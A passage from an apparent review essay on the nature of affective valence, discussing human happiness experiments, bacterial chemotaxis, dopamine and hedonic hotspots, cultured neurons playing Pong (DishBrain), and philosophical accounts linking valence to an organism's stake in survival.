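Vanhasbroeck, Devos and colleagues (2021), in *Testing a computational model of subjective well-being*, repeated the experiment with 50 people and a plan registered in advance. The main results held, and the model explained 54% of the variation. On a scale of 100, each euro of sure reward added 14 points to happiness, each euro of expected value added 6, and each euro of prediction error added 15. Consider a gamble that pays either €0.40 or nothing, with equal chances. Its expected value is €0.20, so the immediate changes in happiness are

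6 × 0.20 + 15 × 0.20 = +4.2 for winning, and

6 × 0.20 − 15 × 0.20 = −1.8 for getting nothing.

A participant who gets nothing is no poorer than before, but she feels worse. A sure €0.20 would have added 2.8 points.

The replication gave weaker evidence that this was the best model. Two alternatives did slightly better overall, one with a separate rate of forgetting for each term and the other with a term comparing the outcome with the best possible one. A model based on outcomes without expectations worked best for 20% of participants. Vanhasbroeck and colleagues also point out that choosing between a sure sum and a gamble with known odds is unlike most decisions in life, where every option may be uncertain.

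These results support Pattisapu and colleagues' definition of valence as utility minus expected utility, except that sure rewards also made people happier, and the definition gives a fully expected reward a valence of zero. One reply is that participants did not know what the next trial would offer, so a sure reward was still good news when it appeared on the screen. The results also fit Carver and Scheier's theory. For someone trying to earn money, each payout is progress, her expectation is the criterion, and her total earnings are the distance covered, which should not affect how she feels. But Carver and Scheier thought the criterion usually shifts slowly, and here it changed with every gamble.

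In 2020, William Villano and colleagues found some support in real life when they asked university students how they felt after receiving exam grades. The difference between students' grades and their predictions was more closely linked to their emotions than the grades themselves. This is an important extension because grades matter more to most students than a few pence. But the researchers did not control what students expected, and pessimists may react differently from optimists to any grade.

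*Neurocognitive biases from the lab to real life* (Vandendriessche and Palminteri, 2023) describes a later study by Villano's group, in which students changed their expectations more readily when a grade was better than they had predicted than when it was worse. This result is about learning, but it also has an implication for feelings. A run of good grades will soon stop pleasing a student if her expectations rise quickly to match them, while bad grades will keep disappointing her if her expectations are slow to fall.

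Rutledge, de Berker and colleagues (2016), in *The social contingency of momentary subjective well-being*, found that people's happiness depended on a partner's rewards as well as their own. Unequal outcomes reduced average happiness, whether the participant got more or less than the partner. A formula for valence that includes only the participant's own winnings would count getting more as better, so it would need an added preference about fairness to account for this result.

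### Does happiness follow reward or learning?

Blain and Rutledge (2020), in *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward*, used a task in which participants had to learn the odds, whereas those in the gambling task already knew them. On each trial, 75 people chose between two racing cars. The screen showed how many points each car would earn if it won, but people had to learn from experience how likely it was to win. The points were random, so they didn't indicate which car was more likely to win. In one half of the experiment, the same car won 80% of the time throughout. In the other half, the better car changed every 20 trials.

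This design separates two errors. The reward prediction error depends on the size of the prize, while the *probability* prediction error depends only on whether the car wins:

probability prediction error = outcome (1 for a win, 0 for a loss) − estimated chance of winning.

Happiness followed the probability error more closely than the reward prediction error. When the better car stayed the same, a model using the probability error explained 50% of the variation in happiness, against 38% for one using the reward prediction error. When the better car changed, the figures were 44% and 39%. Adding the estimated chance of winning raised the probability error model's figures to 58% and 62%. People preferred cars with larger prizes, but the size of the prize had little effect on how they felt when they won, so preference and valence differed. However, the prizes were only points, and Blain and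 Rutledge paid people £10 for taking part, so larger prizes might affect mood more if people could keep them.

The results don't show that people feel good because they are learning, although the paper's title could suggest this. Suppose a participant gives her car a 20% chance and it wins, or gives it an 80% chance and it loses. Her model is equally wrong in both cases, with a surprise of 1.609 nats. But a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, because people want their car to win, so the probability errors are +0.8 and −0.8. With the average weights for the half in which the better car stayed the same, the first result raises happiness by about 0.83 standard deviations and the second lowers it by the same amount.

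Wins and losses alone explained the ratings almost as well. In the half of the experiment where the better car stayed the same, average happiness was 63.8 after a win and 34.5 after a loss. A model that ignored expectations did slightly worse than the best model in that half and slightly better than it in the other, so expectations had a fairly small effect here. The weights also imply that an expected loss still feels bad. When a car with an estimated 20% chance of winning loses, happiness falls by about 0.49 standard deviations. Under Pattisapu and colleagues' definition, a loss that was certain in advance would be neutral.

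The experiment also bears on Joffily and Coricelli's proposal that valence controls how fast an agent learns. People learned about three times as fast when the better car kept changing, but past results influenced their happiness for about the same number of trials in both halves. People whose happiness responded more strongly to errors did not learn faster. Happiness may still influence learning in some other way. Participants also knew in advance whether the better car would change, so they could have adjusted their learning without relying on their feelings.

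People were happier on average when the better car stayed the same (55.0 against 49.5). This might be because uncertainty is unpleasant, but it might also be because they won more often in that half (81% of the time, compared with 63%). People with more depressive symptoms were less happy than others only when the better car changed. That could be because they find unpredictability harder, or because losses affect them more.

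### Surprise and uncertainty in music

Music is a useful test because listeners can enjoy it without winning anything. In 2019, Vincent Cheung and colleagues asked people to rate how much pleasure they got from chord sequences taken from pop songs, without the original melodies and rhythms. They used a statistical model of harmony to estimate how uncertain a listener would be before each chord and how surprising the chord would be. Pleasure was high when listeners were fairly sure what would come next and heard something surprising, and also when they were unsure and heard something unsurprising.

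No rule based only on surprise can explain which chords listeners enjoyed, because the same amount of surprise could be pleasant in one context and not in another. Subtracting the listener's entropy, the surprise she expects on average, doesn't help either. Suppose her entropy is 0.3 nats and the chord has a surprise of 2.3 nats, 2 more than expected. In another passage her entropy is 2 nats and the chord has a surprise of 0.5 nats, 1.5 less than expected. Listeners tended to enjoy both kinds of chord, so a definition in which more surprise than expected is good and less is bad, or the reverse, would be wrong about one of them.

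The theories based on progress can easily explain the second case, because the unsurprising chord resolves the listener's uncertainty. They can explain the first case only if she enjoys making sense of the surprise afterwards. This is plausible, but we can't tell from ratings of whole chords whether the pleasure begins with the surprise or with its resolution.

Benjamin Gold and colleagues also reported in 2019 that people liked music of intermediate predictability best, and that they preferred more predictable music when the context was uncertain. They suggested that the pleasure might be a reward for learning. Van de Cruys and colleagues warn that in such studies, a pattern in average ratings may not appear in any individual, and the same music can be complex for one listener and simple for another. The study is therefore consistent with a preference for learning, but does not show that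 listeners were learning.

Pupil widening is a poor guide to whether a feeling is good or bad. Trapp and colleagues describe an experiment in which listeners' pupils widened more for predictable melodies, and they interpret this as greater arousal and pleasure. But in the snake game, people's pupils widened when they were uncertain about getting a shock.

### Separating error reduction from reward

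A better experiment would vary uncertainty and reward independently. Suppose that on each trial a participant holds a ticket that may be worth £4, and then receives news about it. She makes no choices, so her skill is irrelevant. The table shows six kinds of news and what two simple theories predict.

| The news | Change in entropy (nats) | Change in expected winnings | If falling uncertainty feels good | If better-than-expected reward feels good |
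|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 50% chance of £4 becomes a certain £4 | −0.693 | +£2 | Good | Good |
| A 50% chance of £4 becomes nothing | −0.693 | −£2 | Good | Bad |
| A 10% chance of £4 becomes a 90% chance | 0 | +£3.20 | Neutral | Good |
| A 90% chance of £4 becomes a 10% chance | 0 | −£3.20 | Neutral | Bad |
| A 50% chance of £4 becomes a certain £2 | −0.693 | 0 | Good | Neutral |
| A certain £2 becomes a 50% chance of £4 | +0.693 | 0 | Bad | Neutral |

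The first two rows matter most because the news removes the same amount of uncertainty in both, but the racing-car results suggest that people would feel very differently about the two outcomes. If so, a theory based on falling uncertainty would again need something like Joffily and Coricelli's higher-level expectation of winning.

The last two rows test whether uncertainty matters when expected winnings stay the same. Many people prefer a guaranteed £2 to a 50% chance of £4, so the researchers would first have to find the guaranteed sum that each participant values as much as the gamble. Otherwise, a participant might welcome the £2 because she likes it better than the gamble, not because it removes uncertainty.

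This experiment tests the removal of uncertainty but not its speed. To test speed, researchers could show a participant a blurred picture that gradually becomes clear. If it shows an animal, she wins £2, and if it shows a tool, she loses £2. On some trials the picture would clear faster than she had learned to expect, and on others more slowly. If faster error reduction is pleasant in itself, she should feel better on the fast trials whether she wins or loses, although winning could still feel better than losing. If she cares only about the money, clearing speed should make no lasting difference. Another possibility is that clearing speed makes wins feel better and losses feel worse, as uncertainty did with the film clips.

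Trials without money would test whether progress feels good when nothing else is at stake. Some participants would still want to recognise the picture, and would count doing so as success. Researchers could reduce this problem by measuring beforehand how much each person wants to know what the picture shows. They might also build on the method introduced in *A Neurocomputational Model for Intrinsic Reward* (Chew, Blain and colleagues, 2021) for measuring the affective value of experiences such as playing an instrument without errors. With a common scale for money and progress, an experimenter could estimate how much money would make up for a slower solution.

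## Evidence from single cells, animals, brains and cultured neurons

People in experiments already want things such as money, good marks or the answer to a puzzle, so it is hard to tell what error reduction contributes by itself. Simpler systems have fewer such wants, and biologists can often trace how a signal inside them leads to behaviour. In the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*, they can trace this almost molecule by molecule.

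### How a bacterium finds food

*E. coli* cannot steer. It swims in fairly straight runs, separated by tumbles that turn it in a new, largely random direction. *Excitation and Adaptation in Bacteria* gives the average run as about 1 second and the average tumble as about 0.1 seconds. The cell is too small to compare concentrations at its two ends while swimming, so it compares the present concentration with that of a few seconds ago. It tumbles less often if the concentration of an attractive chemical has risen, and more often if it has fallen.

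Suppose a cell swims back and forth along a line at 30 micrometres per second, and its runs average 1.2 seconds towards food and 0.9 seconds away. On average, it moves 36 micrometres closer on a run towards the food and 27 micrometres farther on a run away, so each pair of runs brings it 9 micrometres closer without it ever choosing a direction.

The cell makes this comparison using a fast process and a slow one. Receptors on its surface control an enzyme called CheA, which activates a messenger protein, CheY, and active CheY makes the cell tumble. When an attractant binds to the receptors, CheA slows down, the amount of active CheY falls and the run continues. Meanwhile, other enzymes add chemical tags called methyl groups to inactive receptors and remove them from active ones. The tags gradually cancel the effect of the attractant, so the number of tags reflects the concentration a few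 seconds ago. As *Imprecision of Adaptation in Escherichia coli Chemotaxis* explains, this feedback returns active CheY to an intermediate level, which is in effect a set point.

The cell therefore returns to its usual rate of tumbling once the concentration stops changing, whether food is plentiful or scarce. *Optimal chemotactic responses in stochastic environments* calls this "perfect adaptation". The cell treats improvement as good, deterioration as bad and any steady state as neutral. Joffily and Coricelli's definition of valence has the same structure, but here the changing quantity is the concentration of a chemical, which the cell can track without a model of the world.

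This is enough for a proto-preference, but the feedback loop doesn't determine which chemicals are good. If attractants sped CheA up instead of slowing it down, the same loop would take the cell away from food. Natural selection favoured the present wiring because it usually, though not always, leads to nutrients. The American biochemist Julius Adler showed in 1969 that *E. coli* also swims towards some chemicals that it cannot use as food.

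Whether the bacterium has valence depends on how valence is defined. Page (2026), in *The Computational Primitives of Adaptation*, proposes that it is one of six basic computations that any adaptive system must perform. His informal test for such basic functions was whether an amoeba could perform them. For Page, valence is just the evaluation of something as favourable or unfavourable to the system's persistence, so *E. coli* probably has it. Carruthers requires more, including a role in learning what is worth having, and a memory that lasts a few seconds can't support much of that learning. Page also expects researchers to be able to disrupt each basic computation separately. That looks difficult in *E. coli*, because the fall in active CheY that marks an improvement also keeps the cell swimming.

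### When the same stimulus changes sign

In people, the same stimulus can change from pleasant to unpleasant within an hour. Michel Cabanac described this in *Physiological Role of Pleasure* (1971). He had volunteers sit in a warm or cold bath and then put one hand in water of various temperatures. Cold water felt pleasant to people who were too hot and unpleasant to those who were too cold. Sugar water also became unpleasant after people had swallowed enough of it, but stayed pleasant if they spat it out. Cabanac called this dependence of pleasure on the body's state "alliesthesia".

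These results support Keramati and Gutkin's view that reward is the body's state moving closer to a set point. Fever, which raises the set point for body temperature, also fits this view. Someone at 38 degrees with a normal set point of 37 is too hot and welcomes a cool cloth. If a fever has raised her set point to 39.5, she is too cold at 38 degrees and wants a blanket. Her temperature and the cloth are the same in both cases, so neither can explain why she welcomes the cloth in only one of them.

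Prediction error about the stimulus can't explain it either, because a volunteer can predict the feel of cold water equally well whether she is hot or cold. An active inference theorist can appeal to a fixed prediction about body temperature, but such a prediction is a set point.

Cabanac also observed that the pleasure fades to indifference once the body is back to normal. This favours the definitions based on rate of change over those based on distance, at least for bodily pleasures. It is less clear what deficit other pleasures reduce, such as watching a sunset.

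### Is dopamine a signal of error or of confidence?

Dopamine is a chemical messenger that researchers have long associated with reward. In an influential 1997 paper, Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague proposed that dopamine neurons signal reward prediction error, to explain recordings from monkeys. This error is the difference between the reward an animal gets and the reward it expected. At first, the neurons fired a burst when a monkey got an unexpected drop of juice. Once the monkey had learned that a cue predicted the juice, they fired at the cue instead. If the juice didn't come, their firing dipped when it was due. The burst, the lack of response to expected juice and the dip match positive, zero and negative errors. As in the gambling experiments, the error has a sign because the monkey already values juice.

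Active inference proposes that dopamine signals the precision of policies, which is the animal's confidence in what it is doing. Philipp Schwartenbeck and colleagues tested this in 2015 with a game in which people could accept a low offer or wait for a high one, at the risk of losing everything. An active inference model predicted people's choices better than models that simply maximised utility, and activity in the part of the midbrain that contains dopamine neurons followed the model's estimates of precision. But brain scans do not measure dopamine directly, and a high offer tends to raise both confidence and expected reward, so the confidence and reward accounts of dopamine often lead to the same predictions.

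The two readings of dopamine disagree when an animal has nothing to decide. In Hesp and colleagues' formula, confidence changes only if an observation makes some policies more probable and others less. If an animal has only one policy, that policy has a probability of 1 before and after any observation, so confidence never changes. Yet dopamine neurons respond to unexpected juice that the monkey did nothing to earn. Defenders of the confidence reading can reply that the monkey still has choices, such as when to lick, and that active inference models with several policies do reproduce the shift of the dopamine burst from the juice to the cue. This reply is reasonable, but it makes the theory depend on which policies the researcher attributes to the monkey.

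Experiments that trigger dopamine neurons artificially provide better evidence. Rats that already know that one cue predicts sugar usually learn little about a second cue presented with it, because they already expect the sugar. In 2013, Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues triggered rats' dopamine neurons just as the expected sugar arrived, and the rats then learned about the second cue. This should happen if a burst of dopamine activity signals that something was better than predicted, but it doesn't obviously follow if the burst signals greater confidence in a policy.

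Other results are hard to explain if dopamine signals only errors in predicting the amount of reward. In 2009, Ethan Bromberg-Martin and Okihide Hikosaka found that monkeys preferred to learn in advance how much water they would get, even though knowing didn't change the amount. The monkeys' dopamine neurons responded to the prospect of information as well as to the prospect of water. Active inference predicts that information has value, while a reward theorist has to count information as another reward. In 2017, Yuji Takahashi and colleagues found that dopamine neurons in rats responded when one flavour of milk unexpectedly replaced another that the rats liked equally. Neither reading in its simplest form explains this, since the milk was no better than expected and gave the rats no obvious reason to be more confident in what they were doing.

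So the reward prediction error still explains the brief bursts best, but it probably doesn't explain everything about them. This fits Colombo and Wright's argument for keeping several partial theories.

### Liking and wanting

Neither reading equates dopamine with pleasure, and the neuroscientist Kent Berridge's work gives a strong reason not to. He distinguishes "liking", the reaction to a reward when an animal gets it, from "wanting", the motivation to pursue it. He measures liking in rats mainly by their facial reactions. They lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, as human babies do. Berridge puts both words in quotation marks because neither process has to be conscious.

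In 1989, Berridge, Isabel Venier and Terry Robinson destroyed nearly all the dopamine in parts of rats' brains. The rats no longer sought food and would have starved without tube feeding, but their faces reacted normally to sugar. Mice with unusually high dopamine worked harder for sweet food but did not seem to like it more.

Berridge and his colleagues found that liking depends on a few small sites, which they call hedonic hotspots. In rats, one hotspot is in the nucleus accumbens and another is in the ventral pallidum, both deep in the front half of the brain. Each is about a cubic millimetre. Another site is in the brainstem. Injecting an opioid drug into a hotspot greatly increases a rat's positive reactions to sugar. In much of the rest of the nucleus accumbens, the same drug makes rats eat more without liking the food more. Damage to the ventral pallidum hotspot can make a rat gape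 at sugar as if it were bitter.

A single number can't represent both liking and wanting, because these experiments change one without changing the other. Both could still depend on the same underlying error. In Keramati and Gutkin's terms, wanting might be the fall in drive that an animal predicts, and liking might be the fall that it senses happening. This would resemble the difference between affective inference theory and the theories that start from the actual rate of error reduction.

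A 2013 experiment by Mike Robinson and Berridge supports part of this idea. They taught rats that when a certain lever appeared, they would get a squirt of very salty water, which they disliked, and the rats learned to stay away from the lever. The researchers then used drugs to make the rats' bodies short of salt. When the lever next appeared, the rats rushed to it and nibbled it, although the salt had never yet tasted good to them. If the lever's value had simply been an average of past experiences, they would have kept avoiding it.

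A prediction based on current need gives the right result. Suppose the drive is the square of the salt deficit, and the squirt's value is the amount by which it reduces the drive. A squirt containing four units of salt is then worth 0 − 16 = −16 to a rat with no deficit and 36 − 4 = +32 to a rat with a deficit of 6.

Addiction is harder to explain this way. Robinson and Berridge argue that drugs can make the brain's wanting system increasingly sensitive, so people crave a drug that they neither enjoy much nor expect to enjoy much. If wanting were only a prediction of how much better the drug would make things, it should fall as the person learns that the drug no longer helps. So even if liking and wanting start from the same error, the signal for wanting can grow without the signal for liking.

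### Rewarding a mouse by silencing neurons

Ahmadlou, Shirazi and colleagues (2025), in *A subcortical switchboard for perseverative, exploratory and disengaged states*, changed what mice found rewarding without giving them anything they needed. They studied the median raphe nucleus, a small region of the brainstem where most neurons release GABA, a chemical that inhibits other neurons. They genetically modified the GABA-releasing neurons so that light would silence them, then gave the mice two holes to poke their noses into, only one of which switched on the light. Mice strongly preferred that hole, so silencing the neurons was itself rewarding.

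The effect was strong enough to overcome fear. Mice normally approach an object only a few times if it smells of fox urine, and they often flee from it. With the neurons silenced, they approached it more often, stopped fleeing, and even grabbed or bit it, which normal mice never did. Even without intervention, the neurons became less active when mice settled down to investigate an object, so silencing them probably exaggerated something that happens naturally.

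The mouse with its nose in the hole was no better fed, no safer and no better informed than before, so reward does not require an external improvement. This doesn't refute the theories based on error, because the neurons might carry an error signal. Silencing them would then have the same effect as removing the error, just as cutting a wire can stop a thermostat's signal for heat. But Ahmadlou and colleagues did not show that the neurons signal an error.

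Some of their other results don't fit a single scale from bad to good, because two rewarding interventions had opposite effects on behaviour. Silencing the GABA neurons made mice stick with what they were doing, even when food had moved to the other arm of a maze. Activating a different group of neurons in the same region made mice explore. Neither result looks like the coasting that Carver and Scheier's theory predicts when things go well. Joffily and Coricelli's proposal that positive valence slows learning could explain why the mice kept going to the empty arm, but not why activating the other neurons made them explore.

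The experiment also does not show whether the mice liked the stimulation or only wanted it, since returning to a hole is evidence of wanting. *Artificial Intelligence and Metazoan Nervous Systems* (Sinmez, van den Hoven and colleagues, 2026) recommends distinguishing an animal's observable response from its internal state, its positive or negative evaluation and any conscious feeling. Ahmadlou and colleagues have good evidence for the first three but did not test for conscious feeling.

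### Neurons that learned to play Pong

None of these experiments tests whether unpredictability is bad in itself. Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues came closer in *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience* (2022) with DishBrain, a system that connected living neurons to a simplified version of the video game Pong. They grew layers of roughly 800,000 to a million cells, taken from mouse embryos or made from human stem cells, on chips that could stimulate the cells and record their activity.

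Eight electrodes stimulated the culture to indicate the ball's position. The location of the stimulation showed the ball's height relative to the paddle, and its frequency rose from 4 to 40 pulses per second as the ball approached. Activity in some areas of the culture moved the paddle up, and activity in others moved it down. Without feedback, a hit would have affected the neurons no differently from a miss, so Kagan and colleagues used the free energy principle to choose feedback for each. A hit produced a short, regular burst of stimulation, and a miss produced several seconds of random stimulation. If neurons act to avoid unpredictable input, they should learn to hit the ball.

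Kagan and colleagues compared the first 5 minutes of each 20-minute session with the last 15, using 101 sessions from nine mouse cultures and 138 from eleven human cultures. The average rally became longer for both mouse and human cultures, but not for three controls: chips without cells, cultures that moved the paddle but got no information about the game, and a simulated paddle that moved at random. The reported *t* values are 6.15 for mouse cells and 10.44 for human cells. If each session contributed one pair of scores, the average improvements were about 0.6 and 0.9 standard deviations of the change between the two periods.

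These effects are fairly large, but the evidence is probably weaker than it looks from the tiny *p* values, because the tests counted each session as independent although many came from the same culture. Human cultures also had more room to improve because they began worse than the empty chips and the random paddle, though they later had longer rallies on average than all the controls. The learning did not clearly last from one day to the next, and the cultures seemed to start again in each session.

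A second experiment varied the feedback. In the "silent" condition, hits had no special signal, and a miss led to a pause without stimulation before the ball restarted in a random direction. In the "no-feedback" condition, the ball bounced off the wall after a miss and play continued. Only the cultures with the original feedback improved significantly over time. The silent group did better than the no-feedback group later in the session, which Kagan and colleagues attribute to the unpredictable restart.

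### Was it the unpredictability?

A punisher is a consequence that makes the preceding behaviour less frequent. Experimenters usually punish animals with something that is already bad for them, such as an electric shock or the loss of food. The cultures in DishBrain received no food and had no known preference for any outcome in Pong, and the researchers designed the punisher to be unpredictable. The experiment is therefore the most direct test so far of whether unpredictable input can act as a punisher, although the signals after hits and misses also differed in several other ways.

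| | After a hit | After a miss |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern | All eight electrodes at once | Random electrodes at random times |
| Voltage | 75 millivolts | 150 millivolts |
| Frequency | 100 pulses per second | 5 pulses per second |
| Duration | 0.1 seconds | 4 seconds, then a 4-second pause |
| The game | Continues | Restarts in a random direction |

Any of these differences might explain the learning. Kagan and colleagues mention that rapid stimulation can strengthen connections between neurons, so the burst after a hit might have preserved the connections that had just produced it, even if the burst's predictability made no difference. They also note that the higher voltage after a miss could force neurons to fire and so disrupt the culture. Connections that led to misses would then keep changing, while those that led to hits would survive. This would resemble the random reorganisation that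 Ashby and Powers described, and would not require the neurons to predict anything.

Another possibility is that the cultures learned to avoid strong stimulation, whether or not it was predictable. In 2001, Goded Shahaf and Shimon Marom repeatedly stimulated cultured neurons until they produced a particular response, then stopped. Over many repetitions, the neurons produced the response sooner. Stopping the stimulation was enough for them to learn, and random stimulation wasn't needed.

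The silent condition does not isolate the effect of unpredictability, because it removed the signal after hits as well as the one after misses. The silent group also outperformed the no-feedback group, which is better evidence for unpredictability because neither group received the high-voltage stimulation. However, the silent group also had a pause after each miss, and it did not improve significantly over time.

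Measurements of the neurons' activity complicate the explanation further. Kagan and colleagues used the entropy of this activity as a rough measure of surprise. It rose after random stimulation, as they predicted, but it also rose after silence. Relative to how often the neurons fired, it was higher after silence than after random stimulation. If surprise in this sense drove learning, silence should have been at least as effective a punishment as random stimulation. Kagan and colleagues reply that the entropy inside a culture need not match the entropy of its input, and they call their results supportive but not conclusive.

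A better test would vary only how predictable the stimulation after a miss is. One group of cultures would receive the same fixed sequence of pulses after every miss. Another would receive the same number of pulses, at the same voltage and over the same time, but in a new random order after each miss. Both groups would get the same signal after a hit, and the ball would restart in the same way. If unpredictability is what punishes the cultures, the second group should learn better. If they just avoid strong stimulation, the two groups should learn about equally well.

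### Later experiments on cultured neurons

Schottlender, Volkova and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Encoding Strategies for Closed-Loop Classification in Biological Neural Networks*, used similar feedback for a different task. A culture of human neurons received electrical versions of handwritten zeros and ones, and a program guessed the digit from the culture's response. Correct guesses led to a short burst at 100 pulses per second, and wrong ones to 4 seconds at 5 pulses per second. Both used the same current strength, which removes one of the differences between the two kinds of feedback in DishBrain.

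The study compared five combinations of methods for delivering the digits and reading the responses. In four of them, accuracy was lower with feedback than without it, falling from 85.9% to 62.1% in one case. In the best combination, it rose from 91.9% to 95.6%. But the 95.6% is the best of 55 sessions, while the other combinations had between one and seven sessions each, and all the results come from a single culture. The program was also trained to read the culture's responses before the feedback began and wasn't updated afterwards, so feedback could have lowered accuracy just by changing the responses, even if they still distinguished the two digits. The study doesn't show that the feedback failed to teach the neurons, but it gives little support to the idea that predictable and unpredictable signals work as a general reward and punishment.

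*Bridging integrated information theory and the free-energy principle in living neuronal networks* (2025) found that estimated free energy fell over 27 experiments of repeated stimulation of neuronal cultures. The estimate assumes that the neurons' activity and the changes in their connections minimise the same quantity, an assumption that makes the network mathematically equivalent to one performing Bayesian inference. Even if that assumption is correct, a culture can get better at modelling its input without treating some inputs as good and others as bad.

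### The dispute over sentience

Kagan and colleagues claimed in their paper's title that the neurons "exhibit sentience", and many neuroscientists objected. In a letter with 30 signatories, *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish*, Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues (2023) challenged the claim that a single layer of neurons had shown intelligent and sentient behaviour. The neuroscientist Tara Spires-Jones found the work impressive but described the results as simple circuit responses of the kind she would expect from neurons (Science Media Centre, 2022).

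Kagan, Razi and colleagues (2023) replied in *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience* that they had meant "sentience" in a modest, technical sense, like "surprise" in the free energy principle. Their original paper defined it as being "responsive to sensory impressions" through adaptive internal processes. They suggested that future papers include glossaries.

This answers the charge that they claimed the neurons were conscious, but also makes the claim much less interesting. *E. coli* responds to sensory impressions and adapts to them, so it would probably count as sentient too. As *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* points out, other writers use "sentience" for experiences that feel good or bad. Most readers of the title would have understood the word in something closer to that sense, but learning to avoid a signal does not show that the signal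 feels bad.

Milford, Shaw and Starke (2023) argue in *Playing Brains* that, on the neuroscientific assumptions of DishBrain's creators, its design may risk causing artificial suffering, and they recommend caution. If avoiding unpredictability were the basis of negative experience, several seconds of random stimulation after every miss could plausibly produce it.

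## Whether a stake in survival makes an evaluation felt

When a culture in DishBrain missed the ball, it got several seconds of noise, but the researchers kept the neurons alive however badly they played. An *E. coli* cell, by contrast, will starve if it keeps swimming away from food. Some philosophers think this dependence makes an evaluation the agent's own, instead of one that a designer or observer has assigned to it. Other theorists argue that an agent with such a stake, and the right signals about it, also feels the evaluation. One can accept the first claim and reject the second. A houseplant needs water to survive, whereas a thermostat doesn't need the room to be at 20 degrees, but few people think the plant feels thirsty.

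### Norms that nobody set

Hans Jonas, a German-born American philosopher, argued in *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966) that living things have a kind of interest that machines lack. A stone can last for a thousand years without doing anything. An organism constantly replaces its own matter, so it doesn't depend on any particular piece of matter, but it must keep finding more or stop existing. Jonas called this "needful freedom". Because an organism exists only through its own activity, and that activity can fail, some things are good or bad for it even though nobody has set a target for it. A thermostat, by contrast, isn't harmed if the boiler breaks and the room stays at 5 degrees for years.

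The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo thought arguments of this kind were incomplete. Self-maintenance distinguishes only between existing and not existing, but a living animal can be doing well or badly. In 2005 he proposed that an organism also needs "adaptivity", the ability to detect that it is heading towards the limits of survival and to change course in time. A candle flame maintains itself by melting the wax that feeds it, but it does nothing different when the wax is running out. A bacterium that swims into poorer water tumbles more often, which changes its direction. Di Paolo later stressed that organisms are "precarious", meaning that the processes inside them would run down if the others stopped supporting them.

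This could explain the highest references in Powers's hierarchy, which nothing above them sets. A body's references would follow from what it needs to continue. Swapping "food" and "no food" would no longer leave everything as it was, since an animal with the swapped preference would die. But a sceptic can accept that animals regulate themselves to persist without agreeing that persisting is good. Jonas answers that existing is something an organism *does*, so its death is a failure of its own activity and not just a rearrangement of matter. That seems enough to make persisting good for the organism in the modest sense that water is good for a houseplant.

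Friston's free energy principle is also about how living things preserve themselves, but the philosopher Kathryn Nave (2022), in *Every body’s gotta eat*, denies that it puts Jonas's idea into mathematics. She argues that the principle treats an organism's existence as the stability of a set of essential variables that supposedly define it. A pebble also stays within a narrow range of states, without any effort. According to New Books Network's *Kathryn Nave, "A Drive to Survive"*, a summary of her 2025 book, she objects that organisms are inherently unstable and continually produce themselves through metabolism.

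According to The Transmitter's *Is our intelligence rooted in how living organisms are organized*, Nave finds more promise in an idea called constraint closure. A constraint is a structure that channels energy, such as a cell's membrane, which holds in the molecules that react with each other. Constraints are closed when the work they make possible also rebuilds them, as when the cell uses energy from those reactions to repair its membrane. A thermostat's casing also holds its parts together, but the heat the thermostat regulates doesn't repair the casing.

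The two views can disagree about what is good for an organism. If an organism exists by staying in its typical states, leaving them should be bad for it, yet a tadpole leaves most of its typical states when it becomes a frog. A defender of the free energy principle can model the tadpole as expecting to become a frog, but this requires already knowing how frogs develop and what they need. Nave's alternative starts from those needs, though constraint closure alone doesn't measure how much better one meal is than another.

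### Moving towards or away from death

In *Affective Valence as the Interoceptive Rate of Change of Jacobian Scale* (October 2026), David Balduzzi defines valence by restating ideas from Jonas and Di Paolo as a measure of how responsive a system is. The Jacobian describes how the system's actions, from moving a limb to firing a neuron, respond to small changes in its internal parameters. Its scale is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, and Balduzzi writes the logarithm of this scale as λ. In a dead organism, no such change would affect any action, so the scale is zero and λ is minus infinity. He calls the states where this is true the terminal set.

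On this account, only a self-sustaining system can have valence. Such a system has essential variables, a term Balduzzi takes from Ashby and defines by three conditions. The system's actions affect these variables, the variables affect its responsiveness, and they can carry it towards the terminal set. Energy reserves and the condition of the body's tissue both qualify. The system must also be a single subject, which at least means that it doesn't divide into parts that have no effect on each other. Its internal inputs, *u*, are signals that depend on the essential variables, such as the activity of pain receptors, hormone levels and forecasts. Valence is

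v = Σ (∂λ/∂u) × (du/dt),

where the sum runs over all the internal inputs. For each signal, the formula multiplies how strongly responsiveness depends on it by how fast it is changing. Valence is positive when the signals are moving the system away from the terminal set and negative when they are moving it closer, and faster movement gives a stronger feeling.

Suppose that an animal's responsiveness is proportional to E/(E + 1), where *E* is its energy reserve as its hormones signal it. Losing one unit changes λ by

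ln(0.750/0.800) = −0.065 if it starts with four units, and

ln(0.500/0.667) = −0.288 if it starts with two.

So the hungrier animal feels the same loss more than four times as strongly. If it instead gains a unit, going from two to three, λ rises by only 0.118, which fits the common finding that bad events affect people more than good ones. Balduzzi compares a body whose reserve signal is blocked to people with long-standing diabetes who no longer notice low blood sugar.

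He counts only signalled changes because a person can become much less responsive without feeling bad. General anaesthesia reduces responsiveness further and faster than almost anything else, but patients don't find it terrible. A stroke can destroy a large region of the brain painlessly, since brain tissue has no pain receptors. But a patient who is awake and paralysed during surgery can suffer acutely, because the paralysing drug leaves the signals from her body intact.

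Balduzzi tested these ideas on a simulated body with an energy reserve, tissue, receptors and a small neural network. When a cue regularly came five steps before a drain on the reserve, valence turned negative at the cue. If the cue was a false alarm, valence turned positive when it ended, although the reserve had hardly changed. In another experiment, he injured one of 32 locations and altered how the body signalled the injury.

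| Condition | Tissue damage | Valence | Human condition it resembles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact body | Yes | Negative, mostly at the injury | Ordinary pain |
| No receptors | Yes, and more of it | Zero | Being born without the ability to feel pain |
| Receptors fire but don't change responsiveness | Yes | Zero | Pain asymbolia, in which people sense pain but don't mind it |
| Receptors fire without an injury | None | Negative | Phantom limb pain |

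Balduzzi acknowledges that these results follow from his definitions and from settings he chose by hand. They show that his formula can represent pain without damage and damage without pain, but any theory in which pain requires a signal could do the same. The simulation matches asymbolia least well, because people with the condition often fail to pull away from harm, while the simulated body still withdraws.

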